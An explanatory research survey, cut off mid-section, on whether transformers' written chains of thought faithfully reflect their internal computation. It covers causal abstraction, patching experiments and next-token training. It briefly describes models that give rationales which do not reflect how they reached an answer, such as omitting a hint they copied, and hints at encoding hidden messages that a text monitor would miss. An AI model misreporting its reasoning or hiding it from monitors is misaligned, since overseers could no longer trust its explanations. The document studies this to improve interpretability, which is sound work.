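# Distributed representations, next-token prediction and the search for a single reasoning chain inside a transformer

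## What a transformer does between a question and a written rationale

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, a fragment at a time. Most models behind current assistants, including ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers, a kind of neural network that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. Given a problem in arithmetic or law, these models can write out several lines of working before the answer. This working is a rationale, and a rationale that comes before the answer is usually called a chain of thought. It reads like an account of how the model reached the answer, but judging whether it is one requires knowing roughly what happens inside the network as the model writes.

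*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of asking a model to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, thinking step by step. A typical reply has six steps: the perimeter is the sum of the sides; one side is missing; Pythagoras's theorem gives its length; 25 + 144 = 169; the square root of 169 is 13; and 5 + 12 + 13 = 30.

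### From the question to one new token

Software first cuts the question into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numerals and punctuation marks from a fixed list. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, the example used here, in August 2025, and the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives its dimensions. The model's list has 201,088 tokens, and the triangle question is roughly twenty tokens long. For each token, the model looks up a stored row of 2,880 numbers called an embedding.

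That row is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position, which every layer reads and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and the layers exchange information only through it. At the outset the vector at "legs" carries information about that one word and nothing about its neighbours. The model then applies 36 layers in order, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. Write h for all the vectors that enter a layer. Leaving out a rescaling step, the layer computes

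h′ = h + Attention(h)

h(next) = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

Both lines add to the existing vector, so the last layer's output is the original embedding plus 72 contributions, two per layer. Whatever an early layer adds stays unless a later one cancels it.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer of gpt-oss-120b has 64 attention heads working in parallel. A head computes a query vector q from the position it is updating, and key vectors k only from that position and earlier ones. In the standard design, a function called softmax then turns the scores q·k/√d, where d is the number of entries in each vector, into positive weights that sum to one. The head uses these weights to mix information from these positions and adds the result to the position it is updating. At the question mark that ends the triangle problem, one head might bring in information from "12" and another from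 "perimeter".

The feed-forward part works on each position separately. In its classic form, it expands the vector, passes every entry through a simple nonlinear function and compresses the result. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of these networks, credits attention mainly with routing information, and the feed-forward parts with transforming features and retrieving facts. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this concerns a right triangle", often as a direction in the space of possible vectors. In gpt-oss-120b, each feed-forward part consists of 128 "experts", and a small router picks four for each token, so only about 5.1 billion of the model's 116.8 billion weights are used for any one token.

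After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary against the vector at the final position, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The forward pass ends there, and its only output is 201,088 probabilities, one for each possible next token.

A separate routine then draws a token. Its temperature setting divides the scores before the softmax, so a low value concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. Its top-p setting keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) lists Kimi K3, an open model from July 2026, with a fixed temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95. These settings leave a good deal to chance, so two rationales for the same question can differ from the first word even though the first forward pass gave the same probabilities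 both times.

### Each written token comes back as input

The new token goes onto the end of the text, and the lengthened text goes through the network again. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k))

where S(0) is the user's question, S(k) is the text after k rounds, M is one pass together with the draw, and ⊕ means "append". The six-step reply about the triangle takes well over a hundred rounds. In practice the software keeps a cache of keys and values from earlier positions to save work, but, as Levy and colleagues point out, the cache contains nothing that the tokens alone would not reproduce.

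A transformer writing a rationale has been compared to a person in a room with a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word before each reset. This person would write down intermediate results, perhaps in a private shorthand, and would do some sums mentally without recording them.

A later pass can use attention to draw on activations from all earlier positions, whether cached or recomputed, including partial results that no written word expresses. But this information only moves up through the layers. At later positions, layer 21 and above can use what layer 20 produced at an earlier one, but layer 5 cannot. A result from a late layer can reach the first layers only as a written token.

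Writing out steps can help in large part because it lets a transformer perform more operations in sequence. Within a single pass, the model computes in parallel across all the positions of the question and all the heads of a layer, but the number of layers limits how many operations can happen one after another. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on multi-step reasoning, calls depth the primary bottleneck for reasoning that stays inside the activations, and theorists have proved formal limits on what one pass can do. Writing extends the sequence of operations for as long as the text continues, but each token requires a full pass.

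Researchers first exploited this through prompts. In 2021 and 2022, Nye, Wei, Kojima and their colleagues had models produce intermediate steps by showing them worked examples or adding an instruction such as "let's think step by step". This technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, raised accuracy on multi-step problems. Developers later trained models to reason at length regardless of the prompt. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b to solve problems through chains of thought using reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights so that rewarded outputs become more likely. The model has three levels of reasoning effort. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, its accuracy without tools was 56.3% at the low level and 95.8% at the high level. The smaller gpt-oss-20b writes more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per AIME problem on average. Some 2026 models, including Kimi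 K3 and GLM-5.3, have no setting that turns reasoning off, while others let the user choose. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) reports experiments on DeepSeek-V4-Flash with and without reasoning, run through two names for the same model.

### What a symbolic reasoning chain would be, and where to look for one

A symbolic reasoning chain is an ordered series of discrete steps, each with a definite content and each used by the next. A hand-written program for the triangle has one:

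```
c_squared = 5*5 + 12*12
c = sqrt(c_squared)
perimeter = 5 + 12 + c
```

After the program's first line runs, the variable `c_squared` holds 169. If someone pauses the program there and changes the value to 196, the program finishes with 31 instead of 30. A reader can find the steps without interpreting anything, and the changed result shows that the later steps use the earlier ones.

A proof is just as orderly, but its steps are arranged to justify the result. Each line follows from lines above it, so a reader can check the proof without learning how the mathematician found the result. Levy and colleagues stress that a rationale, likewise, may be a valid derivation of the answer without being the derivation the network carried out. There is good reason to suspect this in the triangle example, because 5, 12, 13 is among the best-known right triangles and its perimeter may well have appeared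 in the model's training data.

Someone could look for a chain like the program's in a transformer's weights, in its activations for one input, or in the text it writes.

The weights are the fixed numbers that training produced. They are the closest thing to the program's source code. They are the same for the triangle question as for a request for a soup recipe, and no part of them is specific to this triangle. The input determines where each head draws its information from and which four experts the router selects. A route, meaning a series of components through which information passes from the input to the answer, therefore exists only for a particular input.

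Weights can still hold reusable mechanisms, and researchers have managed to read them in very small models. Elhage and colleagues took toy transformers with a single layer of attention and no feed-forward layers, and multiplied out the weights into separate paths from input to output. This gave them tables with entries of the form "if A came earlier and B is the current token, C becomes more likely". They reported much less success with feed-forward layers, which hold about 98% of the weights of gpt-oss-120b.

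The activations are the numbers the network computes for one input, so a route for the triangle question would have to be in them. For a twenty-token question, the residual stream alone, counted once per layer, contains about two million numbers (20 × 2,880 × 36), none with a label like `c_squared`. If the network does represent "the third side is 13" at some point, an investigator has to find it as a pattern across many numbers. That pattern may overlap with others in the same numbers, an arrangement called superposition.

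Researchers call what they find there a circuit, meaning a set of components or features and the connections that carry information between them. A circuit may account for a whole class of tasks or for a single query. Barez and colleagues note in their survey that most current methods for discovering circuits explain why the model chose one specific token, and that behaviour that spans many tokens remains hard to trace. A successful trace of the final "30" would cover only one of the hundred-odd passes behind the reply.

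The written text is far easier to read than the model's activations, and it affects later computation because every token returns as input, but that doesn't make it an explanation. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence from the mathematics of counting. The program repeatedly reads the list so far and appends the next entry, producing 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. It needs every earlier number to compute 42, but the list doesn't state the rule that generates it. They then imagine a variant that adds 10 to each number when writing it and subtracts 10 when reading it. This program works equally well, but its list is 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and anyone who took those numbers at face value would be wrong about all of them. These thought experiments show that text can be useful to a process without describing it, but not how often this happens in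 language models.

### The disagreement

Researchers disagree about what to expect from a search for a single reasoning chain. In their position paper, Barez and colleagues argue that the transformer's architecture creates a mismatch between its computation and its written rationale. The network computes in many components at once, while a rationale proceeds one step at a time and so can capture at most one of several simultaneous pathways. They suggest that a model given 24 ÷ 3 may, in parallel, recognise a memorised fact, place it in the eight times table and compute the division, even if its rationale shows long division. They acknowledge that the evidence comes mainly from smaller models but expect the mismatch to persist in larger ones.

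By contrast, a survey by Pan and colleagues describes findings from several teams that, when a question requires two facts in succession, early layers identify the intermediate item and later layers use it. This looks like a short chain spread across the network's layers. But the survey also reports that models often skip the intermediate item and go from question to answer by a learned association, so a chain that researchers find for one question may be absent for the next.

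Others hold that on hard tasks the text is the computation, since the model cannot reach the answer without writing the steps down. On that view, it makes little sense to ask whether the rationale matches some hidden original. Barez and colleagues discuss this as an alternative to their own position and accept much of it. They add that a model might use its chain of thought to reach the answer on one prompt and write one that plays no part in reaching it on another. The triangle and the 20,000-token competition problem could easily differ in this way, and the rationale alone would not show whether the model had relied on it in either case.

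## Turning a rationale into a claim that can be checked

The six-step reply about the triangle is easy to believe, but it would be just as easy to believe if the model had remembered the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, draw the distinction most later work uses. An explanation's plausibility is how convincing people find it, and its faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. They imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the program's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in this situation, because the judge will act on it.

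A reader can judge from the text alone whether a rationale is plausible, but checking whether it is faithful requires comparing it with what happened inside the model. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought methods from 2024 and 2025, and found that 217 based a method or a safety argument on the rationale being a true account of the model's computation. To test whether it is, researchers first have to turn the rationale into a claim specific enough that it could be shown to be false.

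### The triangle as a causal graph

A causal graph consists of variables and, for each variable, a rule that determines its value from other variables. The triangle rationale needs only four variables: the legs a and b, the hypotenuse c and the perimeter P.

c = √(a² + b²)

P = a + b + c

Arrows run from the legs a and b to the hypotenuse c, and from all three to the perimeter P. For legs of 5 and 12, the graph gives a hypotenuse of 13 and a perimeter of 30, as the rationale does. It also gives results for other leg lengths, and for cases where someone changes c but not the legs.

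Suppose instead that the model recalls the perimeter directly from the legs. The graph then has no c, only a stored perimeter for each pair of legs. Both graphs give 30 here, so we can't tell them apart by checking the answer. Changing c would change the answer only in the graph that contains c.

No number in the network is labelled c, so the claim also needs an alignment, which specifies which of the network's numbers stand for c and how to read a value from them. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define when a small graph H is a correct simplification of a network L. For every intervention i on the network that has a counterpart ω(i) in the graph, it must be true that

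τ(L after i) = H after ω(i)

where τ translates the network's numbers into values of the graph's variables. In other words, an investigator who changes the network and then translates the result should arrive at the same values as one who makes the corresponding change in the graph. If so, the graph is a causal abstraction of the network. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) adds a condition that is easy to forget: an algorithm is a faithful interpretation of a network only relative to a particular alignment. A failed test may therefore mean that the graph is wrong, or only that the investigator looked for c in the wrong place.

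### Swapping in another triangle's hypotenuse

The standard way to change c is an interchange intervention, a form of patching. The investigator runs the network on one input, the source, and records the activations aligned with c. The investigator then runs the network on another input, the base, and replaces the same activations with the recorded ones.

Suppose the base is a triangle with legs 5 and 12, and the source is a triangle with legs 8 and 15 and hypotenuse 17. If the model gets the perimeter by adding the hypotenuse to the legs, it should now answer 5 + 12 + 17 = 34. If it recalls that a 5, 12, 13 triangle has perimeter 30, it should still answer 30.

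An answer of 34 would be hard to explain by memorization. The source triangle has a perimeter of 40, so neither run gives 34 without the swap, and sides of 5, 12 and 17 don't make a proper triangle, since 5 + 12 = 17. An answer of 40 would suggest that the overwritten activations carried the whole source problem, or its answer, rather than just the hypotenuse.

An answer of 30 is harder to interpret. The model may not have used the hypotenuse, but the investigator may also have chosen the wrong activations, or the model may have reached the answer by another route. If the model has already written "13", later passes can read that number through attention, so the swap must also cover that position. Even 34 leaves some doubt, because swapping activations that held the square of the hypotenuse (289 in place of 169) would also produce it.

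One swap is weak evidence, so investigators run many and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps for which the network and the graph give the same output. This can be well below ordinary accuracy. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a toy network with two true-or-false inputs that gives the right output on all four possible inputs. In 6 of the 32 possible swaps, however, its output differs from the graph's, so its interchange intervention accuracy is only 81.25% and it does not fully follow the steps in the graph.

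Geiger and colleagues give an example in which a network matches the graph perfectly. The task is to answer "true" if both of two pairs of shapes match or if neither does, and "false" otherwise. They set the weights of a small network by hand so that four neurons represent whether the first pair matches and four others represent whether the second does. In one case, the base input is a triangle with a triangle, then a triangle with a square, and the source input is a square with a triangle, then two triangles. The correct answer to each is "false", because exactly one pair matches. But when the four neurons for the first pair take their values from the source, the network proceeds as if neither pair matched and answers "true", as the graph predicts. The network and the graph agree on every swap, including the 531,441 that replace both intermediate values from separate sources.

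*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) calls perfect abstraction unlikely in networks trained on complex tasks, so it uses the accuracy as a graded measure.

The score also depends on which swaps the investigator runs, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the theory does not specify them. Ten right triangles with different hypotenuses make 100 ordered pairs of base and source. A model that recalls all ten perimeters will agree with the graph only on the ten pairs in which a triangle is swapped with itself. Such swaps change nothing, and Geiger and colleagues point out that on them the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy. Another model might compute all ten hypotenuses and use nine of them, but for legs of 5 and 12 ignore the 13 and recall 30. It would score 91%,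 yet the rationale about the 5 and 12 triangle would be false. To test that rationale, an investigator should keep 5 and 12 as the base and vary the source. If the rationale is true, a source with legs of 3 and 4 should give 22, and one with legs of 20 and 21 should give 46.

### How much detail the graph should have

The graph above leaves out the numbers 25, 144 and 169, which appear in the rationale. It could have included them, or left out more. Geiger and colleagues show that any alignment amounts to dropping some variables, merging others into one, and merging some of the values a variable can take.

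Applying these operations as far as possible leaves only an arrow from the legs to the perimeter. Any network that gives correct perimeters fits this graph, whether it calculates them or recalls them, so almost any rationale that ends in the right answer would pass. At the other extreme, a graph could have a variable for every activation, and no six-step rationale could match it.

A claim can also specify a value too precisely. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson target, it is misleading to say that the crimson caused the peck, because the bird would have pecked at scarlet too. Similarly, if a model rounds its answers to whole centimetres, a hypotenuse of 13.2 would still give an answer of 30, so the cause is better described as a hypotenuse of "about 13".

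Between these extremes, the right level of detail depends on what the reader wants to rule out. The graph needs c to distinguish calculation from a recalled perimeter. It also needs the 169 to distinguish Pythagoras's theorem from a memory that 13 goes with 5 and 12. A network that retrieved the 13 from memory and then added up the three sides would pass the swap at c because it used the hypotenuse, even though it didn't use the theorem. The investigator should choose the level of detail before running the test, because a graph can always be made coarser until the rationale passes.

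### The four requirements

Barez and colleagues define an explanation as faithful if it describes a correct causal abstraction of the computation that produced the output. An abstraction keeps the parts that matter causally and drops the rest, so they don't require a rationale to include every internal operation. They cite the philosopher Will Fleisher's argument that an idealised model of this kind may be enough for real understanding. A rationale for the triangle can omit the rescaling between layers without misleading anyone.

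They then list four requirements. The first, causal relevance, applies to each step. If someone can replace a step with its negation and still get the same answer, the step was irrelevant. This test is demanding for a model with several routes to an answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) acknowledges that the steps of such a model can look decorative even if the model does reason through them, because the other routes still produce the answer when one step is gone.

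Causal dependence means that the conclusion must depend on the reasoning given for it. Barez and colleagues imagine adding a false hint to the triangle question, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". The model writes the same derivation as before, but at the end it copies 32 from the hint instead of writing 30, and it doesn't mention the hint. The steps about the hypotenuse may be correct, but the model answered 32 because of the hint.

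Completeness means disclosing every critical cause of the answer, and the unmentioned hint violates this too. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava object to a common test that labels a rationale unfaithful whenever it omits a hint that affected the answer. They argue that the test wrongly counts incompleteness as unfaithfulness, and that some loss is inevitable when a distributed computation is turned into a linear account. In some of the models they studied, more than half of the rationales flagged by this test were faithful by other measures. They are right that an omission doesn't make the remaining steps false. But the hint in the triangle example changed the answer from 30 to 32, and a reader can't learn from the rationale why the model said 32. Leaving out a memorised association that merely reinforced a correct calculation is less objectionable.

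The last requirement is soundness, meaning that the reasoning follows the standards of logic, law or whatever else governs the task. Barez and colleagues seem inconsistent about whether it is necessary. They say that it is not strictly required, since a model can reason incorrectly, but later call all four requirements jointly necessary. They argue for including it because people sometimes want models whose reasoning is sound and easy to follow, so that they can learn from it. That is reasonable to want, but it does not affect whether a description of the model is true.

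Suppose a model forgets to take the square root of 169, adds 5 + 12 + 169, answers 186 and writes down exactly those steps. Its rationale is faithful even though its reasoning is wrong. If a model instead recalls the answer 30 and writes a flawless derivation, its rationale is sound but unfaithful. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Oana-Maria Camburu that distinguishes faithfulness to the model's own decision process from a correct argument for solving the task. Soundness is better left out of the definition of faithfulness and assessed separately. Barez and colleagues leave it out of their own short summary, in which an explanation must identify the causally important factors and correctly describe how they relate.

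Unsound text can still be useful evidence. In another of their examples, the model gives the hypotenuse as 16 but later adds 13 to the other sides. Using 16 would give 33, but the model answers 30, so something it did not report must have replaced the 16. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, uses such inconsistencies. It counts a rationale as faithful only if the output forms a coherent argument and the stated reasoning affects the answer. It presents this test as a practical proxy because researchers have not agreed on a definition of faithfulness and nobody can interpret all of a model's activations.

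### Three claims that people run together

Someone who calls the triangle rationale faithful might mean that the written text caused the answer, that the steps it names occurred inside the network, or that it left out nothing important. Some imagined cases show that one of these claims can be true while another is false.

| What the model does | Did the text cause the answer? | Did the named steps occur inside? | Was everything important included? |
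|---|---|---|---|
| Works out 13 and then 30 in its first pass, and writes both down afterwards | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recalls 30 and writes a derivation to go with it | No | No | No |
| Works out 13, writes it and uses it, while a recalled 30 pushes the same way | Yes | Yes | No |
| Works out 13, then copies 32 from a hint | Only the last line | Up to the 13 | No |

Barez and colleagues call a rationale "causal" if its steps correspond to activations that measurably affect later steps and the answer, even if it leaves out other important causes. This claim falls between those in the last two columns. The rationale in the third row is causal but not fully faithful.

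Much of the research concentrates on whether the text caused the answer. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in an essay on the forum LessWrong titled *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought), argues that researchers do so because it is the easier thing to test. Nobody knows in full how a model reached its conclusion, so experimenters check whether the answer depends on anything besides the text. They are testing a simple diagram:

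question → text → answer

According to nostalgebraist, a rationale can reflect the model's actual reasoning without fitting this diagram. On an easy question, the model may settle the answer in one pass, and the text and the answer then both reflect that earlier reasoning. The first row of the table is an example. Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, call text post-hoc if the model produces it after the conclusion is already guaranteed, and see no strong reason to expect such text to be faithful. That is a fair default, but post-hoc text can still be accurate.

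The diagram is not sufficient either. A model could write an argument that the answer is A because of B, while its choice of words encodes a hidden message that the answer is A because of C. The answer would then depend entirely on the text, but not in the way a reader would expect.

Fitting the diagram may not even be desirable. In the essay's thought experiment, an experimenter asks a subject what language people speak in Paris, then takes control of the subject's voice and makes the subject say that everyone in France speaks Italian. The subject regains control just in time to supply the last word, "French." That answer is true, but the experimenter records the subject as unfaithful because it doesn't follow from the preceding words.

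The diagram does have defenders. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, make it their standard, because a person monitoring a model through its text can miss anything that bypasses the text. With P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer, they require

- sufficiency: H(A | C) is low, so little uncertainty about the answer remains for someone who has the text;
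- completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, so the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer once the text is known;
- necessity: changing C changes A.

The rationale in the first row of the table fails their standard but meets nostalgebraist's notion of faithfulness. It is an accurate report, but the model can reach the answer without it, and their standard requires the rationale to be necessary. That stricter requirement makes sense for monitoring, but it excludes too much as a definition of a true account.

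The three conditions can also admit too much, even when the text contains no hidden message. Suppose the model recalls 30 from memory when it reaches step 6, writes "= 30 cm", and then copies that number into its final answer. The text determines the answer, the prompt adds nothing more, and changing the 30 in step 6 would change the answer. All three conditions hold, even though the model didn't use the hypotenuse to get the answer. An investigator therefore has to check individual steps, which in this case means checking whether the 13 in step 5 helped produce the 30 in step 6.

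## What next-token training does and does not guarantee

Whether the 13 in step 5 helps produce the 30 in step 6 depends on what the model learned in training. In most of that training, the model predicts the next token of existing text and is scored only on the probabilities it outputs.

### The loss and what it leaves open

For a training text with tokens x(1) to x(T), the loss is

L = −Σ log p(x(t) | x(1), …, x(t−1))

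where the sum runs over every position t. Training lowers this number by adjusting the weights a little at a time, following its gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.693 nats, and one to which it gave 0.9 adds 0.105.

Suppose a training text is a worked solution to the triangle problem that ends in "30". One set of weights might add up the three sides the text has just listed, while another might recognise the triangle from the question and ignore the working. If both give "30" a probability of 0.9, the last token adds 0.105 nats to the loss in each case. The loss depends only on the probability, so it is the same whether or not the network's computation matches the text.

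These two sets of weights would score differently on other triangles. For legs of 20 and 99, a model that only recalls perimeters might give the correct answer, 220, a probability of 0.01, which adds 4.6 nats to its loss. A model that adds the sides would have the same loss as before. Training on varied problems therefore favours general methods, but a general method need not be the one in the text, and a model can use one while still remembering the perimeters of familiar triangles.

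The loss also covers every token of the working, so the model learns to write out working as people do. When people explain a solution, they are usually describing the method they used, but the model learns to produce that description whether or not it uses the method.

When a user asks a model "how did you do it?", the model also predicts text that would plausibly follow the question. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) makes this point about Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model whose explanation of how it added two numbers described carrying the one, although its activations showed a different procedure. The model learned to explain sums by imitating the explanations in its training data, and learned to do sums through whatever weight changes made the answers more likely. Different components can do these two jobs, and the loss doesn't compare the explanation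 with the computation. The explanation may still be right, for instance if the model happens to use the textbook method.

### The objective and the interface

"Next-token prediction" can mean the training objective (the loss above) or the output interface, through which a trained model emits one token per pass. An objection to one may not apply to the other. For example, gpt-oss-120b still emits one token at a time after reinforcement learning, even though that stage of training rewards whole answers.

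*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument by Kambhampati and colleagues that a system which spends constant time on each token can't do principled reasoning on its own. The argument would apply however the system was trained, because it concerns how the system generates text. It is weaker for a model that writes out its working, since a longer text allows more computation.

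Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, criticise the next-token training objective, particularly teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier tokens at every position during training. Their test uses a star-shaped graph, in which several arms of nodes lead away from a centre. The model receives the connections in scrambled order, together with the centre and the node at the tip of one arm, and must write the path from the centre to that tip. Only the first move is hard, because choosing the right arm requires working back from the tip. After that, the model can find each node by looking up a single connection.

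During training, the model always sees the correct first node before it predicts the second. It soon learns the lookup, which Bachmann and Nagarajan call the "Clever Hans cheat" after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's cues. Once the lookup predicts the rest of the path, only the first node still provides a signal about how to choose an arm, and it provides too little. When the trained model must write a path unaided, it is likely to start down a wrong arm and keep going. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes this as a mismatch between training, where the earlier tokens are always right, and use, where the model depends on tokens it generated itself.

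Working back from the tip gives a lower loss than guessing, but training fails to find that solution. With five arms, guessing the first node gives a loss of log 5, or 1.61 nats, and working back gives none. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments, models could learn the task once the correct earlier nodes were no longer in the input, though *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that this did not work consistently. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) reports reliable success with an objective that makes the model predict tokens from later parts of the sequence as well as earlier ones. So teacher forcing can be an obstacle, at least on a task built so that every step but the first is trivial. Experiments on ordinary language models suggest that it doesn't generally prevent them from looking ahead.

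### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had it write a rhyming second line. One completion was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found active features for "rabbit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed these features, the model ended on "habit" much more often and also changed the words before the rhyme, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit".

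The researchers could also make the model end a line with a word that didn't rhyme. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the planning stage, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. For example, after a first line about grey clouds and falling rain, it wrote "And all the world is wet and green".

This evidence comes from a few persuasive examples in one closed model, and, as Maar and colleagues point out, nobody outside Anthropic can reproduce it. They looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. For each of ten families of rhyming words, they averaged the activations near the end of 85 opening lines. They then subtracted one family's average from another's to get a vector, which they added at a single token of a new opening line to steer the model from one rhyme to the other. After a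 line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the vector for "-ight" added, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

For most of the models, steering produced the target rhyme about as often as the model rhymed correctly without it. Maar and colleagues also checked whether the middle of the second line led toward its final word. They deleted the first line and the final word of the second, then had each model fill in that word again. All the models chose a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance, even though the remaining text gave no sign of coming from a rhyming couplet.

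A model that writes one token at a time can therefore select a later word in advance and then write the words that lead to it. It could likewise select an answer before writing the rationale. Maar and colleagues make this connection, arguing that when experimenters bias a model towards a wrong answer and it writes a chain of thought justifying that answer, it must already have represented the answer. But a rhyme requires planning only one target word at the end of a short line, which is much less than holding a series of reasoning steps in advance.

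### Why training prepares for later tokens

A score for predicting the next token may seem an unlikely source of activations about a word several tokens away. But the loss is a sum over positions, and later positions use attention to read what earlier ones computed. If ℓ(j) is the loss at position j, then training adjusts the computation at position i according to the gradient of

ℓ(i) + ℓ(i+1) + … + ℓ(n)

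*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two ways this sum could produce useful preparation. In pre-caching, the later terms lead the model to compute something at position i that is useless there but helps at later positions. With breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps it predict the next token, and this happens to be useful later too.

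To tell these apart, they trained "myopic" models, in which later losses did not influence the computation at earlier positions. They first used an artificial task whose target sometimes depended on the sines of the previous ten inputs, so it helped to compute each sine in advance. In one version, the ordinary model reached a loss of 0.003, while the myopic model reached 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. Next-token training can thus produce pre-caching when a task requires it.

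Ordinary text required much less pre-caching. A small GPT-2 model reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that could not see earlier tokens reached 5.33. The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier tokens, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, but the largest model Wu and colleagues tested had only 2.8 billion weights.

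Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found that myopic training had a larger effect on tiny models trained on children's stories, raising their loss from 2.53 to 3.29. Their method also blocked adjustments to the weights that compute keys and values for earlier positions. Wu and colleagues had allowed these adjustments, which may account for some of the difference. Rofin and colleagues also attribute some seemingly useless features to the transformer's use of the same weights at every position, which makes a feature learned for one position appear at others. In a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, this weight sharing explained why the activations also represented squares that had no bearing on the next legal move.

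Rofin and colleagues found that the features in Gemma 2 that most affected later predictions contributed less than others to forecasting tokens several places ahead. They take this as strong evidence that such forecasts come from breadcrumbs rather than implicit planning. This finding and the rhyming experiments can both be right, because a rhyme chosen at the line break is useful immediately. The choice between "like" and "a" after "His hunger was", for example, depends on it. A feature for "rabbit" could therefore arise from the immediate loss and still work as a plan. For someone judging a rationale, the fact that activations can hold an unwritten target matters more than which part of the gradient put it there.

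### When small models use the written step

None of this shows whether a model trained on written reasoning will use it. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied this in transformers small enough to train from scratch many times. Each training text was a chain such as

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The first expression is the question, the second is the rationale, and the last number is the answer. Numbers wrap around at 97, so 18 − 19 gives 96. The experimenters trained three-layer transformers on two million chains, some of which they had corrupted. They replaced a number in the question at one rate and the intermediate result, here 18, at another, but left the final answer unchanged.

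They define faithfulness in two ways. Under the consistency definition, the model must write the correct step and answer for every question. Under the stricter intervention definition, the answer must also follow from the written step after an experimenter changes that step. If the experimenter replaces the 18 with 50, a model that reasons stepwise should answer 50 − 19 = 31. A model that still answers 96 has computed its answer from the question instead of the written step.

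A model trained on uncorrupted chains could reach zero loss by computing the answer from the question, from the written step or from a mixture of the two. All three methods would pass the consistency test, but only using the step would pass the intervention test. The trained models used the step. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a bias in training towards simpler rules, since computing the answer takes one operation from the step and two from the question. When they made the questions harder without making the last step harder, the models kept using the step at higher levels of corruption.

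Corrupting the training data can make one route to the answer give a lower loss than the other. If 1% of questions and 10% of intermediate results contain a random number, answering from the intermediate result (the written step) is right about 90% of the time, and answering directly from the question about 99% of the time. A model trained on this mixture first learned the format and then reasoned stepwise. Later it entered a mixed phase, in which it spread its probability almost evenly over all 97 numbers whenever the question and the written step disagreed. Finally, it ignored the step. With 10% corruption in both places, the model got no further than the mixed phase. With 10% in the questions and 1% in the steps, it continued to reason stepwise.

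For each rate of errors in the questions, both measures of unfaithfulness stayed near zero until the rate of errors in the steps passed a threshold, and then rose sharply. Below the threshold, they stayed near zero even where skipping the step would have lowered the loss slightly.

So even when the loss doesn't determine whether a model uses the written steps, training can still favour using them. It is much less certain that this happens in a large model. For the triangle, adding the three written sides is easier than calculating the perimeter from the legs, but recalling a familiar perimeter may be easier still. Training on worked solutions that contain a mistake but end in the right answer would also push a model towards ignoring the working. These experiments covered one kind of arithmetic with a single intermediate step, and they did not include reinforcement learning.

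### What rewarding the answer adds

In reinforcement learning on outcomes, the model writes its own rationale z and answer o to a question x, and a checker gives a reward R(o) that depends on the answer alone. In the simplest version of the method, each attempt moves the weights in the direction

R(o) · ∇ log p(z, o | x)

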